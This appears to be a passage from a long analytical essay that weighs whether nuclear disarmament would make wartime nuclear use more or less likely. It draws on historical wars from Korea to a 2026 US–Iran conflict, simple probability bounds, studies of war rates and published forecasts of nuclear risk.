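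Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded Truman in January 1953, was readier to use nuclear weapons. Schelling mentions that Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, deplored the "taboo" on them. Schelling dates the remark to 1963, but Dulles died in 1959, so the year should almost certainly be 1953. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting on 31 March 1953 record Eisenhower and Dulles agreeing that the "tabu" would have to be destroyed. Dulles conceded that world opinion ruled out using the bomb for the time being. In May the council accepted a plan that included atomic weapons if the United States had to expand the war in Korea.

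The Korean War ended in an armistice in July 1953. Eisenhower and Dulles later credited their nuclear threats, but Stalin had died in March and China was tired of the war, so historians disagree about whether the threats mattered.

Schelling writes that governments "probably" did not seriously consider using nuclear weapons in the wars he lists. That is too optimistic about Korea, where two US presidents considered it. Still, the United States fought there for 37 months with nuclear bombs available and never used one. In the Second World War, it had to develop the bomb first and used it 44 months after Pearl Harbor.

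### The Middle East, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Within a day, Egyptian troops had crossed the Suez Canal in large numbers, Syrian tanks had broken into the Golan Heights, and some Israeli leaders feared for the country's survival. Israel probably had between ten and twenty nuclear weapons.

In 2008 Arnan Azaryahu, who had been an aide to an Israeli minister, told the historian Avner Cohen that on 7 October 1973 the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had proposed that Israel prepare a nuclear demonstration. Prime Minister Golda Meir and two senior ministers refused, he said. Azaryahu was waiting outside the room and heard this from his minister, so his account, given 35 years later, is second-hand. A 2013 study by the American research institute CNA, which Cohen co-wrote, concluded that Israel probably did take some precautionary steps with its nuclear forces, but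 found no good evidence for more dramatic stories of a nuclear ultimatum.

The worst danger to Israel in the 1973 war lasted only a few days. By the second week Israel was advancing on both fronts, and most of the fighting was over in under three weeks. Egypt and Syria also had limited aims, since they mainly wanted to recover land they had lost in 1967. It is unclear whether fear of an Israeli bomb led them to limit their aims. In any case, Egypt's army was too weak to go much further without air cover.

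Near the end of the war, the Soviet Union threatened to send troops to save an encircled Egyptian army. The United States raised the alert level of its forces, including its nuclear forces, on the night of 24 October. The Soviet leaders did not send troops, and the ceasefire held.

Israeli leaders are said to have discussed a nuclear demonstration, as in 1967. This is the only one of the sixteen wars in which a nuclear-armed state had good reason to fear for its existence, so it is the closest to the desperate situation in which Chinese and American players turned to nuclear weapons in recent war games. But the fear passed quickly, and it is unclear what Meir would have done if Israeli lines had collapsed.

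### When both sides had the bomb

In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao, a small island in a river on their border. The fighting killed at least dozens of men, perhaps hundreds. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, and China may have had about fifty, with few means of delivering them. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear plants. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October and put their forces on alert. By then the two governments had begun to talk, and the crisis faded.

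China's arsenal was so small and exposed that a first strike might have destroyed most of it. According to the theory of crisis stability, this was dangerous for both sides, but the Soviet Union did not strike. Soviet leaders could not be sure of finding every Chinese weapon, and even a successful strike might have left them in a long war with the world's most populous country.

The Kargil war was bloodier. In the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, India discovered that Pakistani soldiers had occupied mountain posts on its side of the line that divides Kashmir. India regained the posts in about eleven weeks and lost more than 500 soldiers. Estimates of Pakistan's losses range from a few hundred to several thousand.

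Both sides limited the war. India forbade its air force to cross the Line of Control, although this made the Pakistani positions harder to attack and their supply routes almost impossible to cut. Pakistan pretended that the intruders were local militants and did not send its main army to support them. Bruce Riedel, who advised President Clinton on the region, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs in early July that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible deployment. Clinton raised this with Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, on 4 July, and Sharif agreed to withdraw. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, denied the report and wrote that the country's nuclear weapons were not yet operational.

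In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and on 7 May it attacked nine places in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir. Over the next three days the two countries fought with aircraft, drones and missiles. On 10 May Indian missiles struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but its defence minister then denied that it had taken place. A ceasefire began that afternoon.

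India had struck deep inside Pakistan without a nuclear reply, and Indian leaders said afterwards that they would no longer tolerate "nuclear blackmail". They may conclude that they have more room for conventional war than they had thought, and go further next time. The strike near the nuclear headquarters was the sort of incident Posen warned could lead to nuclear use by mistake. The conflict is a weak test of that theory, because the fighting lasted only four days, little territory was lost and neither army was in danger of collapse.

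### Ukraine in the autumn of 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and put its nuclear forces on a special alert three days later. The threat was aimed mostly at NATO, whose members were sending Ukraine weapons. Nuclear use against Ukraine itself seemed most likely that autumn, when Ukrainian troops broke through near Kharkiv and threatened about 30,000 Russian soldiers around the southern city of Kherson. On 21 September President Putin promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and said this was not a bluff. Nine days later Russia claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson.

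American officials feared that Russia might use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The journalists Bob Woodward and David Sanger reported in 2024 that intelligence analysts thought the chance of this could rise to 50 per cent if Ukraine trapped the Russian army at Kherson or looked able to retake Crimea. The New York Times reported in November 2022 that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how they might use a nuclear weapon. The American government warned Russia of "catastrophic consequences", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats.

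In early November Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson across the Dnipro river. The 50 per cent estimate cannot be checked, because it was conditional on a disaster that did not happen. Russia was able to save its army by retreating, and a government that could not retreat might have acted differently.

Ukraine later crossed other supposed limits. Its troops invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 its drones destroyed or damaged Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. The attack on the bombers is better evidence than any war game that a state can lose some of its nuclear forces without using the rest, though most of Russia's warheads are on missiles and submarines that the drones did not hit.

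### Threats and denials in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel have been at war with Iran, with pauses, since 28 February 2026. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but it has not acted as if it expected a nuclear attack. After American airstrikes in June, it fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran* (2026). Inkstick's *Why Didn't US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate* (2026) notes that America's nuclear arsenal did not make Iran give in, though the two countries had gone to war twice in about a year.

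The first nuclear scare came on 7 April. President Trump threatened that a "whole civilization will die tonight" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump's dire warning to Iran*), and Vice President Vance said American forces had tools they had not yet decided to use. When an account linked to Kamala Harris said Vance had implied a nuclear strike, the White House denied it and called its critics "absolute buffoons" (Daily Sabah, 2026, *White House rejects claims Vance remarks hinted at Iran nuclear strike*). Within hours Trump agreed to a ceasefire.

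Trump has since ruled out nuclear use at least three times. His answers appear in Arab News (2026), The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran* and Reuters' *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026):

| Date | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | "No, I wouldn't use it" | conventional weapons had already "decimated" Iran, and nobody should ever be allowed to use a nuclear weapon |
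| 31 August | "What a stupid question" | Iran was already defeated |
| 15 October | "I wouldn't use nuclear" | "We don't have to" |

The autumn scare was about Pickaxe Mountain, the tunnel complex near Natanz. Trump had been threatening to attack it since at least July, when *What is Pickaxe Mountain* (Yeung, 2026) reported that Israel believed Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium there. On 1 November the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, a former ally of Trump, wrote on X that the administration "may be within days of launching a nuclear strike on Iran". Carlson said that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, was pressing for the strike and that no conventional weapon could reach the tunnels. He expected a decision by 7 November, according to *Tucker Carlson Says Trump Is Considering a Nuclear Strike* (DeCamp, 2026). *Trump threatens to give Iran "the hammer" as Carlson alleges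 nuclear plot* (Cole, 2026) reported that the post had more than 48 million views by the next day.

Carlson gave no evidence, and the White House said he had "no insight into military planning". But on the day of Carlson's post, Trump told a rally in Iowa that "at some point we're going to have to give them the hammer", and the next day he told Fox News that hitting Pickaxe Mountain was "not a big deal" and could take less than an hour, as Croucher reported.

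Carlson was at least partly right about the engineering. In *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like*, Cook (2026) reports that some estimates put the core of the complex 100 metres underground, which even the largest American conventional bombs would struggle to reach. William Alberque, a former NATO official, told Cook that the United States might first use conventional bombs to dig into the mountainside, so that a nuclear bomb dropped into the hole would do more damage underground and spread less fallout. The attackers would still be guessing, because no plans of the complex are publicly available, and the bomb would be unlikely to destroy Iran's uranium. Cook considered any nuclear strike very unlikely.

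On 7 November, the last day of Carlson's forecast, the United States was indeed bombing Iran again. Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026) describes conventional airstrikes on Iranian defence systems, which Trump called "minor strikes". On 26 November, Trump said that if the United States attacked again it would "absolutely" hit Pickaxe Mountain, but that it had seen no "real activity" there, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*. He announced no decision. By 4 December, the United States was blockading Iran's ports and had destroyed two mine-laying drones in a week, and there was still no peace agreement, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Neither the United States nor Israel had used a nuclear weapon.

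Nobody outside the government knows how seriously American officials considered a nuclear strike. The public learned how far Truman and Eisenhower had gone toward using nuclear weapons in Korea only when the records were opened decades later. On the public evidence, Carlson's claim is a rumour, and what it predicted did not happen by the stated deadline.

Of the countries on the list, Iran in 2026 most closely resembles the loser of a race to rearm, since its enemies have nuclear weapons and are fighting partly to stop it from building one. In Schelling's first scenario, the leading state uses nuclear weapons against such a programme. The United States and Israel have used only conventional weapons, but they had complete control of the air, and Iran had shown no sign of being about to finish a bomb. A state that had just built its first two or three bombs, and thought its rival was a week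 behind, would be under much more pressure to use them.

### Why they held back

Mutual deterrence can explain why India and Pakistan kept their wars small. It explains much less about the sixteen wars against opponents without nuclear weapons. Some of those opponents had a nuclear-armed backer, as China and North Vietnam did in the Soviet Union. Argentina and Iraq had none, yet Britain and the United States did not use nuclear weapons against them.

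Schelling therefore treats the nuclear taboo as a separate restraint. Tannenwald thinks it is partly moral, and that many leaders came to see nuclear use as something a civilised country does not do. T. V. Paul, another political scientist whom Schelling cites, instead calls it a tradition that leaders follow mainly to protect their country's reputation and avoid setting a precedent. If Paul is right, the restraint should fail once the stakes are high enough, whereas a moral ban could hold even when nuclear use would benefit the country.

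Survey experiments suggest that ordinary Americans have only a weak moral objection to using nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a sample of Americans whether to use nuclear or conventional missiles to destroy a hypothetical terrorist laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. About a fifth preferred nuclear missiles when both types were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when nuclear missiles were twice as likely to succeed.

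In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked survey respondents to imagine a stalled American invasion of Iran. Respondents could choose to continue the invasion, which was expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers, or to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad, which would kill 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb, and 48 per cent still did when it would kill two million. That choice has not arisen in the real war with Iran, since Trump told Newsmax in October that he was not considering ground troops.

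Later experiments have had more mixed results. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells, in *Still Taboo?* (2021), found that support for nuclear use fell when people read vivid details of what the weapons do. The public does not make the decision, though. Reid Pauly studied war games that American officials and officers played during the Cold War and found that the players were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president can order a nuclear attack without approval from Congress or the generals, so the taboo may fail if the president does not share it, even if most officials do. *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) raises this concern, arguing that Trump has many of the psychological traits that could lead a president to use the bomb unwisely.

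Trump himself mainly gave another explanation, that the weapons were not needed. In all three answers he said that conventional force was enough, and in only one did he say that using a nuclear weapon would be wrong. A leader who refrains because conventional force is enough might decide differently if it failed.

Nuclear weapons have often had little military value in the wars that nuclear-armed states fought. In 1966, American scientists from JASON studied their possible use in Vietnam and concluded that they would bring no decisive advantage, because the enemy's forces were small and scattered in the jungle. Using them would also have encouraged the Soviet Union or China to give similar weapons to the other side, which could have aimed them at much better targets, the large American bases. A great-power war would offer more tempting targets, such as fleets, airfields and landing forces.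 Pickaxe Mountain is unusual because a nuclear weapon might do something there that conventional weapons could not, though even it might fail.

The stakes were also usually low for the nuclear-armed side. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, but both could withdraw without fear of invasion, and withdrawing harmed them much less than becoming the first country since 1945 to use a nuclear weapon would have. This explanation fits most of the sixteen wars well, but it is the least reassuring one for a great-power war, in which a defeated government might not survive.

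Luck has played some part too, though nobody can measure how much. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American warships dropped small signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One of the men on board later said that the exhausted captain ordered the torpedo readied before other officers calmed him, though this account is disputed. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, and the two countries were not in a crisis. The same accident might have escalated the conflict if it had happened on 9 May 2025, when they were fighting.

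### How much sixteen wars can prove

Suppose every war of a certain kind has the same chance *p* of turning nuclear, and the wars do not influence each other. The chance that *n* of them all stay conventional is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The *95 per cent upper bound* is the value of *p* at which that record would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten wars, the upper bound is about 26 per cent. If the true risk were higher than that, ten wars without nuclear use would be surprising. The true risk may be far lower than the bound.

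| Kind of war | Cases without nuclear use | Upper bound on the chance per war |
|---|---|---|
| One side armed | 16 | 17% |
| Both sides armed, limited fighting | 3 | 63% |
| Full-scale war between armed great powers | 0 | none |

The bottom row matters most to the argument about great-power war, but no war in that category has happened. The record is therefore consistent with any chance of nuclear use in such a war, from zero to 100 per cent.

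Even the 17 per cent bound is too low, because the wars were not independent. The United States fought half of them, with much the same doctrine and often the same advisers, and each war without nuclear use made the next leader more reluctant to break the precedent. If the sixteen wars provide only as much information as five independent ones, which is a guess, the bound rises to 45 per cent.

The record also looks better because it starts just after the only nuclear attacks in history. If the war against Japan is included as a war between an armed state and an unarmed one, nuclear weapons were used in one case out of seventeen, and the upper bound rises from 17 to 25 per cent. There is good reason to leave it out, because in 1945 the bomb was new and there was no taboo against using it. But leaders in a disarmed world might also be subject to different norms from today's.

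The wars also differed in how much they threatened the nuclear-armed state. Britain could have lost the Falklands without endangering its survival. Counting only wars in which a nuclear-armed state feared for its survival leaves one case, Israel in 1973. With a single case, the upper bound on the probability of nuclear use in such a war is 95 per cent.

The wars also varied greatly in length. A four-day conflict like that of May 2025 provides almost no evidence about what would happen in the sixth month of a war. Each case gives only a minimum for the time to first use. In Korea, that time would have been more than 37 months, but how much more is unknown.

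The record is hardest to interpret because states choose which wars to risk. Nuclear-armed states attack countries they expect to beat with conventional weapons, and their opponents often limit their aims, as Egypt did in 1973. Crises that look likely to turn nuclear, such as the one over Cuba, tend to end before a war begins, so they are not counted as wars. Suppose, for illustration, that most possible wars carry a 1 per cent chance of nuclear use and a few carry a 50 per cent chance. If leaders fought twenty of the safer wars and avoided all the dangerous ones, the chance of no nuclear use would be 82 per cent. The record would look excellent even though each war they avoided would have carried a 50 per cent chance of nuclear use. A war between nuclear-armed great powers would very likely belong to the more dangerous group.

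## Does sooner also mean likelier?

Leaders who avoid the most dangerous wars reduce the number of nuclear attacks without making any single war safer. A comparison between a disarmed world and an armed one therefore has to include how often wars happen. The risk within a war also has two parts, since somebody must have a weapon before anyone can use it:

R = W × L × U

- *R* is the yearly rate of wartime nuclear use.
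- *W* is the yearly rate of great-power war.
- *L* is the chance that such a war outlasts the delay before weapons are ready.
- *U* is the chance that somebody then uses them.

*L* depends on how long wars last. The simplest assumption is an *exponential distribution*, in which an ongoing war has the same chance of ending each month, however long it has lasted. If the average war lasts *m* months and the delay is *d* months, then *L* = e^(−*d*/*m*). The table uses an average of 36 months and a 30 per cent chance that ready weapons are used. All the inputs are illustrative.

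| World | Delay | Chance that a war outlasts it | Wars out of 100 that turn nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-invented | 60 months | 19% | 6 |
| Disarmed | 12 months | 72% | 21 |
| Armed | none | 100% | 30 |

Compared with 1939, surviving knowledge makes nuclear use sooner and almost four times as likely. Compared with today, a great-power war in a disarmed world is only 0.72 times as likely to turn nuclear, but such wars may be more frequent. The disarmed world has less wartime nuclear use if its great-power wars are less than about 1.4 times (1 divided by 0.72) as frequent as the armed world's. If the armed world had one such war a century, the disarmed world would break even at one every 72 years.

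### What moves the break-even point

Miles expects leaders in a disarmed world to be more willing to use a bomb once they have one. The last column of this table shows the case where they are twice as willing.

| Delay before weapons are ready | Break-even ratio of wars, equal chance of use | Break-even ratio, use twice as likely in the disarmed world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.59 |
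| 12 months | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 36 months | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 60 months | 5.29 | 2.65 |

Where the ratio is below 1, the disarmed world must have fewer great-power wars than the armed one just to do equally well. Delay makes little difference until it is long compared with the wars themselves. By this formula, a state that could reassemble its weapons in a month would gain almost nothing from dismantling them. Doubling the chance of use cancels about 25 months of delay. But leaders could become only so much readier to use nuclear weapons. If armed great powers would already use them in 60 per cent of their wars, disarmed ones could not do so twice as often.

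The exponential curve is also an assumption made for convenience. By one reasonable count, great powers fought each other eight times between 1815 and 1945: in the Crimea, in Italy in 1859, in the Austro-Prussian, Franco-Prussian and Russo-Japanese wars, in the two world wars, and on the Mongolian border in 1939. Four of the eight wars lasted more than a year, and only the Second World War lasted more than five. If that record held, half of all great-power wars would end before a 12-month delay was over, and the break-even ratio would be 2.

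The three factors are also not independent. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) models two states whose temptation to strike first depends on how well the other could strike back. A stronger temptation makes them much less likely to fight a conventional war. If this carried over to a disarmed world, a high *U* would lead to a low *W*. But Trager's states already have nuclear weapons, so a conventional war immediately exposes them to a nuclear strike. An aggressor in a disarmed world could hope to win before anyone had a bomb.

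### Pairs of states with the bomb

Whether disarming would raise the war rate depends on how much nuclear weapons have been lowering it. Political scientists usually study this by recording, for every pair of countries in each year, whether the two fought and how many of them had nuclear weapons, then controlling for factors such as distance and alliances. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war was more likely when only one of the pair had nuclear weapons and that the odds fell sharply when both did.

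In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) reanalysed the data from earlier work which implied that two nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found no significant difference. Bell and Miller (2013) had already traced the 2.7 million figure to a computational error, which they could find because the journal required authors to deposit their data and code.

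The raw numbers show how little there is to work with. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, tabulates Rauchhaus's data:

| Pairs of states | Pair-years without war | Pair-years with war |
|---|---|---|
| Both nuclear-armed | 805 | 0 |
| All others | 454,752 | 62 |

Statisticians call a pattern like this *separation*: one category contains no events at all. An ordinary regression then has no finite best estimate, because a stronger effect always fits the zero a little better. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, warns that the usual repair often builds in too much prior information and gives overconfident results. In the simplest case the repair amounts to adding half an event to every cell of the table. Beiser-McGrath shows that this can reverse the finding. Half a war in 806 pair-years is a higher rate than 62½ in 454,815, so war now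 looks about four and a half times as common between nuclear powers. (Beiser-McGrath, working from rounded rates, says six.)

A simpler calculation avoids the regression. If nuclear pairs had fought at the same rate as other pairs, they would have had 0.11 wars in those 805 pair-years, so zero wars would be the likely result even if nuclear weapons had no effect. The 95 per cent upper bound on the war rate of nuclear pairs is about 0.37 per cent per pair-year, 27 times the rate for other pairs. The zero also depends on excluding the Kargil war of 1999, which Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) note in *No paradox here?* passed the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. If it were counted, nuclear pairs would have about nine times the average rate.

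Yet the average is a poor standard. Most of the other pairs are countries like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about, whereas the nuclear pairs include the United States and the Soviet Union. Those two might have fought without the bomb, so zero wars could be a remarkable record. Bailo and Goldsmith try to estimate what would have happened without the bomb for three hostile pairs: India and Pakistan, China and India, and the United States and North Korea. They compare each pair with a weighted mixture of other pairs that resembled it before both sides had nuclear weapons. They tested whether the bomb encourages conventional fighting by making all-out war seem unlikely, and found this pattern in only one of the three pairs.

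Studies of smaller conflicts give nuclear weapons some credit:

- Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, examined every international crisis from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were slower to turn to violence. Crises themselves were about as common.
- *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023), a reanalysis of Bell and Miller's data, finds that nuclear-armed states are less likely to be the targets of military disputes.
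- Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that nuclear-armed pairs were significantly more likely to fight indirectly.

The last result suggests that some of the missing wars were fought elsewhere instead. Beardsley and Asal also found that states still working on a bomb had more crises than other states, which is a bad sign for a world where powers are rearming.

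Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst who opposes rapid abolition, sees Ukraine as the clearest case of nuclear deterrence. In *Why a nuclear weapons ban would threaten, not save, humanity* (2024), he argues that Russian nuclear threats have kept NATO from joining the fighting directly, and that abolition could bring back long wars between great powers. Bell and Miller argue that nuclear-armed states also seldom fight because conventional war between great powers is extremely costly and most nuclear-armed states are far apart. Both reasons would still apply after disarmament. It is also hard to credit nuclear weapons alone for the absence of war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact because, as *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* points out, both alliances spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional attack.

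Judging from this literature, nuclear weapons probably deter some attacks on their owners, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Is the long peace more than luck?

Great powers have not fought a full-scale war with each other since 1945, or since 1953 if the Korean War counts as one. Historians call this the *long peace*. *Is War Disappearing?* describes the broader thesis that international conflict is becoming less likely and less deadly. If the long peace is only luck, we can learn little from it about nuclear weapons.

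Suppose wars on the scale of the two world wars had a constant 2 per cent chance of starting each year, or about two a century. The chance of 81 years without one would be 0.98⁸¹, or 19 per cent, so such a run would not be very unusual. The peace would have to last about 148 years before the chance fell below 5 per cent. If the yearly risk had dropped to 1 per cent in 1945, the chance of 81 years without such a war would be 44 per cent. That is a little over twice as high, so the record is some evidence for the lower rate.

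Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tests the idea more thoroughly in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). Following Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of the statistics of war, Clauset simulates many alternative histories in which wars break out at a constant average rate and each war's death toll is drawn at random from the real ones. If hardly any of them contained a stretch as quiet as the one after 1940, something must have changed. The real record has five large wars between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years on average. In a related 2018 article, Clauset concluded that such a stretch was not unusual, and that the peace would need to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

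The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019) by separating how often conflicts start from how far they escalate. Conflicts became less frequent only after the Cold War, and he found no sign that they had become less likely to escalate. Nuclear weapons don't explain this timing well, since both superpowers had them from 1949.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, whose work *Forecasting* (2020) reviews, go further. They argue that large wars are too far apart for a few decades of relative peace to be statistically meaningful. *Forecasting* also quotes a nineteenth-century writer who was impressed that the country had just had nearly forty years of peace, "a circumstance unparalleled" in history.

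Some evidence points the other way. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) estimates that if the pattern of battle deaths changed, it most likely did so in 1950. That date would fit the nuclear explanation, but it would fit the founding of the United Nations and NATO equally well. The uncertainty is large, and 1939 and 1965 are also likely candidates. A change in 1939 would have come before the bomb.

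The war rate may not be constant. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) reports that the gaps between conflicts of the same two states follow a power law, which produces more very short and very long gaps than a constant rate would. Two states that have just fought are then likely to fight again soon, but the risk falls gradually over decades of peace. If great powers follow the same pattern, disarmament after a long peace would not return them to the war rate of 1914.

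Clauset's test cannot rule out a fall in the war rate, because wars are so rare that it could detect only a very large one. The comparison between worlds needs a much finer measurement. The 81 years without a great-power war since 1945 barely help to distinguish a rate of one such war a century from a rate of 1.4, because they favour the lower rate by only about 1.4 to one.

### What forecasters expect

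Forecasts combine this thin record with people's judgement of current politics. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, collected estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war. These are some of the figures in 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*:

| Who made the forecast | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed for Senator Richard Lugar, 2005 | nuclear attack | 2.21% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | a nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 0.54% |
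| Nuclear experts, 2022 | the same | 0.61% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, 2024 | nuclear detonation as an act of war | 0.92% |
| Users of Metaculus, 2024 | nuclear exchange | 0.28% |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The forecasts define the event differently, which explains part of the eightfold spread. All the forecasts were made before the war with Iran that began in 2026.

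80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war by 2050 at about one in three. Counting from 2024, that is roughly 1.5 per cent a year, or one war every 65 years. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.54 per cent by this rate suggests that about a third of great-power wars would turn nuclear. The share implied by the forecasts should be lower than this, because some nuclear attacks would happen outside great-power wars. The figure is rough because different people made the two forecasts, but it is close to the 30 per cent in the first table.

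If the armed world has a great-power war every 65 years, the disarmed world would have the same amount of wartime nuclear use with one every 46 years. By the count above, there was one every 16 years between 1815 and 1945. If a disarmed world returned to that rate, and half its wars lasted long enough for somebody to rebuild nuclear weapons, it would have about twice as much wartime nuclear use as the forecasts imply for the armed world.

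Assuming a full return to that rate seems too pessimistic, because the powers of 1870 did not have to worry that a long war would end with nuclear weapons, and they expected a conventional war to be less destructive. But the drop from 65 years to 46 is much smaller than the drop to 16, so wartime nuclear use could rise after disarmament even if war remained much less common than it used to be.

### Attacks that need no war

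The formula covers only nuclear use in a great-power war. Existing weapons could also go off by accident or be launched because of a false alarm, even without a war.

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system showed five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and did not report them. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a research rocket for an American submarine missile. Russia had received notice of the launch, but it had not reached the operators, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to retaliate. 80,000 Hours lists both among the closest calls. It also lists accidents, including one in 1961 in which two nuclear bombs fell from an American aircraft over North Carolina. Five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed.

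An accidental explosion would probably involve one weapon, but a false alarm could lead a government to fire hundreds, because a government that fires on warning is trying to launch its missiles before the enemy destroys them.

These risks add a fourth term, *A*, to the armed world's total:

R = W × L × U + A

If great-power war occurs once a century and carries a 30 per cent chance of nuclear use, the armed world's wartime rate is 0.3 per cent a year. The disarmed world's break-even ratio rises from 1.4 to 1.9 if *A* is 0.1 per cent, and to 2.8 if *A* is 0.3 per cent, as large as the wartime risk. Nobody knows the real value of *A*. No such attack has occurred in 81 years, which is compatible with a yearly risk anywhere from zero to 3.6 per cent.

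In a disarmed world, *A* would be close to zero in peacetime, because no government would have a missile to launch. It would rise during a race to rearm, when inexperienced crews would handle new weapons and rely on improvised warning systems. But a race would last for months, whereas nuclear-armed states run the risk every day.

### Counting the dead

The formula counts one nuclear war whether one side drops two bombs or both sides fire a thousand. There are about 12,000 nuclear warheads today, according to 80,000 Hours. A state that had just rebuilt its first weapons might have three.

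Expected damage is the rate of each kind of war multiplied by the average number of people it kills. In the following invented example, the disarmed world has twice as many great-power wars as the armed world, well above the break-even ratio of 1.4. Nuclear use kills 200 million people on average in the armed world and 5 million in the disarmed one. The conventional part of a great-power war kills 50 million in either world, somewhat fewer than the Second World War did.

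| | Armed | Disarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power wars per century | 1 | 2 |
| Wars with nuclear use per century | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Expected nuclear deaths per year | 600,000 | about 21,500 |
| Expected conventional deaths per year | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths per year, total | 1,100,000 | about 1,020,000 |

The disarmed world is worse when measured by first use, with more than 40 per cent more nuclear wars than the armed world, but it has only one twenty-eighth as many expected nuclear deaths. It would still have fewer expected nuclear deaths as long as its average nuclear war killed less than 70 per cent as many people as the armed world's.

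Including conventional deaths almost closes the gap. If nuclear use in the armed world killed 100 million people on average instead of 200 million, the disarmed world would have the higher total. Kallenborn's case against abolition rests on dangers beyond deaths in the fighting: a great-power war could wreck the international cooperation and facilities humanity needs to counter other threats to its survival, speed up the development of dangerous technologies, and set off a rapid and unstable return to nuclear weapons.

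The average death toll in the armed world depends heavily on how often limited nuclear use grows into general nuclear war, as it did in three of the eight CSIS games with nuclear attacks on enemy targets. It depends even more on how nuclear war affects the climate. Kallenborn cites a 2022 study estimating that soot from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could cause a famine that killed more than five billion people. If only one nuclear war in ten had that result, the famine would add 500 million deaths to the average, and the armed world in the example would be far worse regardless of how its conventional wars compared.

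Scientists disagree about this *nuclear winter*. 80,000 Hours describes two groups that modelled the same war between India and Pakistan, with 100 bombs, each about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues found that temperatures would fall by 1 to 2°C for several years. A team at Los Alamos found a fall of at most half a degree, mostly near the poles. The main unknowns are how much soot burning cities would produce and how much of it would reach the upper atmosphere.

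The dispute also matters for a disarmed world, because a great power that has begun to rebuild could build 100 small bombs. Under the RAND analysts' proposal, a state that had kept its fissile material might have a thousand weapons or more within months. The assumption of 5 million deaths therefore holds only if the war ends soon after the first bombs. The longer both sides keep building, the closer the damage comes to that of a war between nuclear-armed states.
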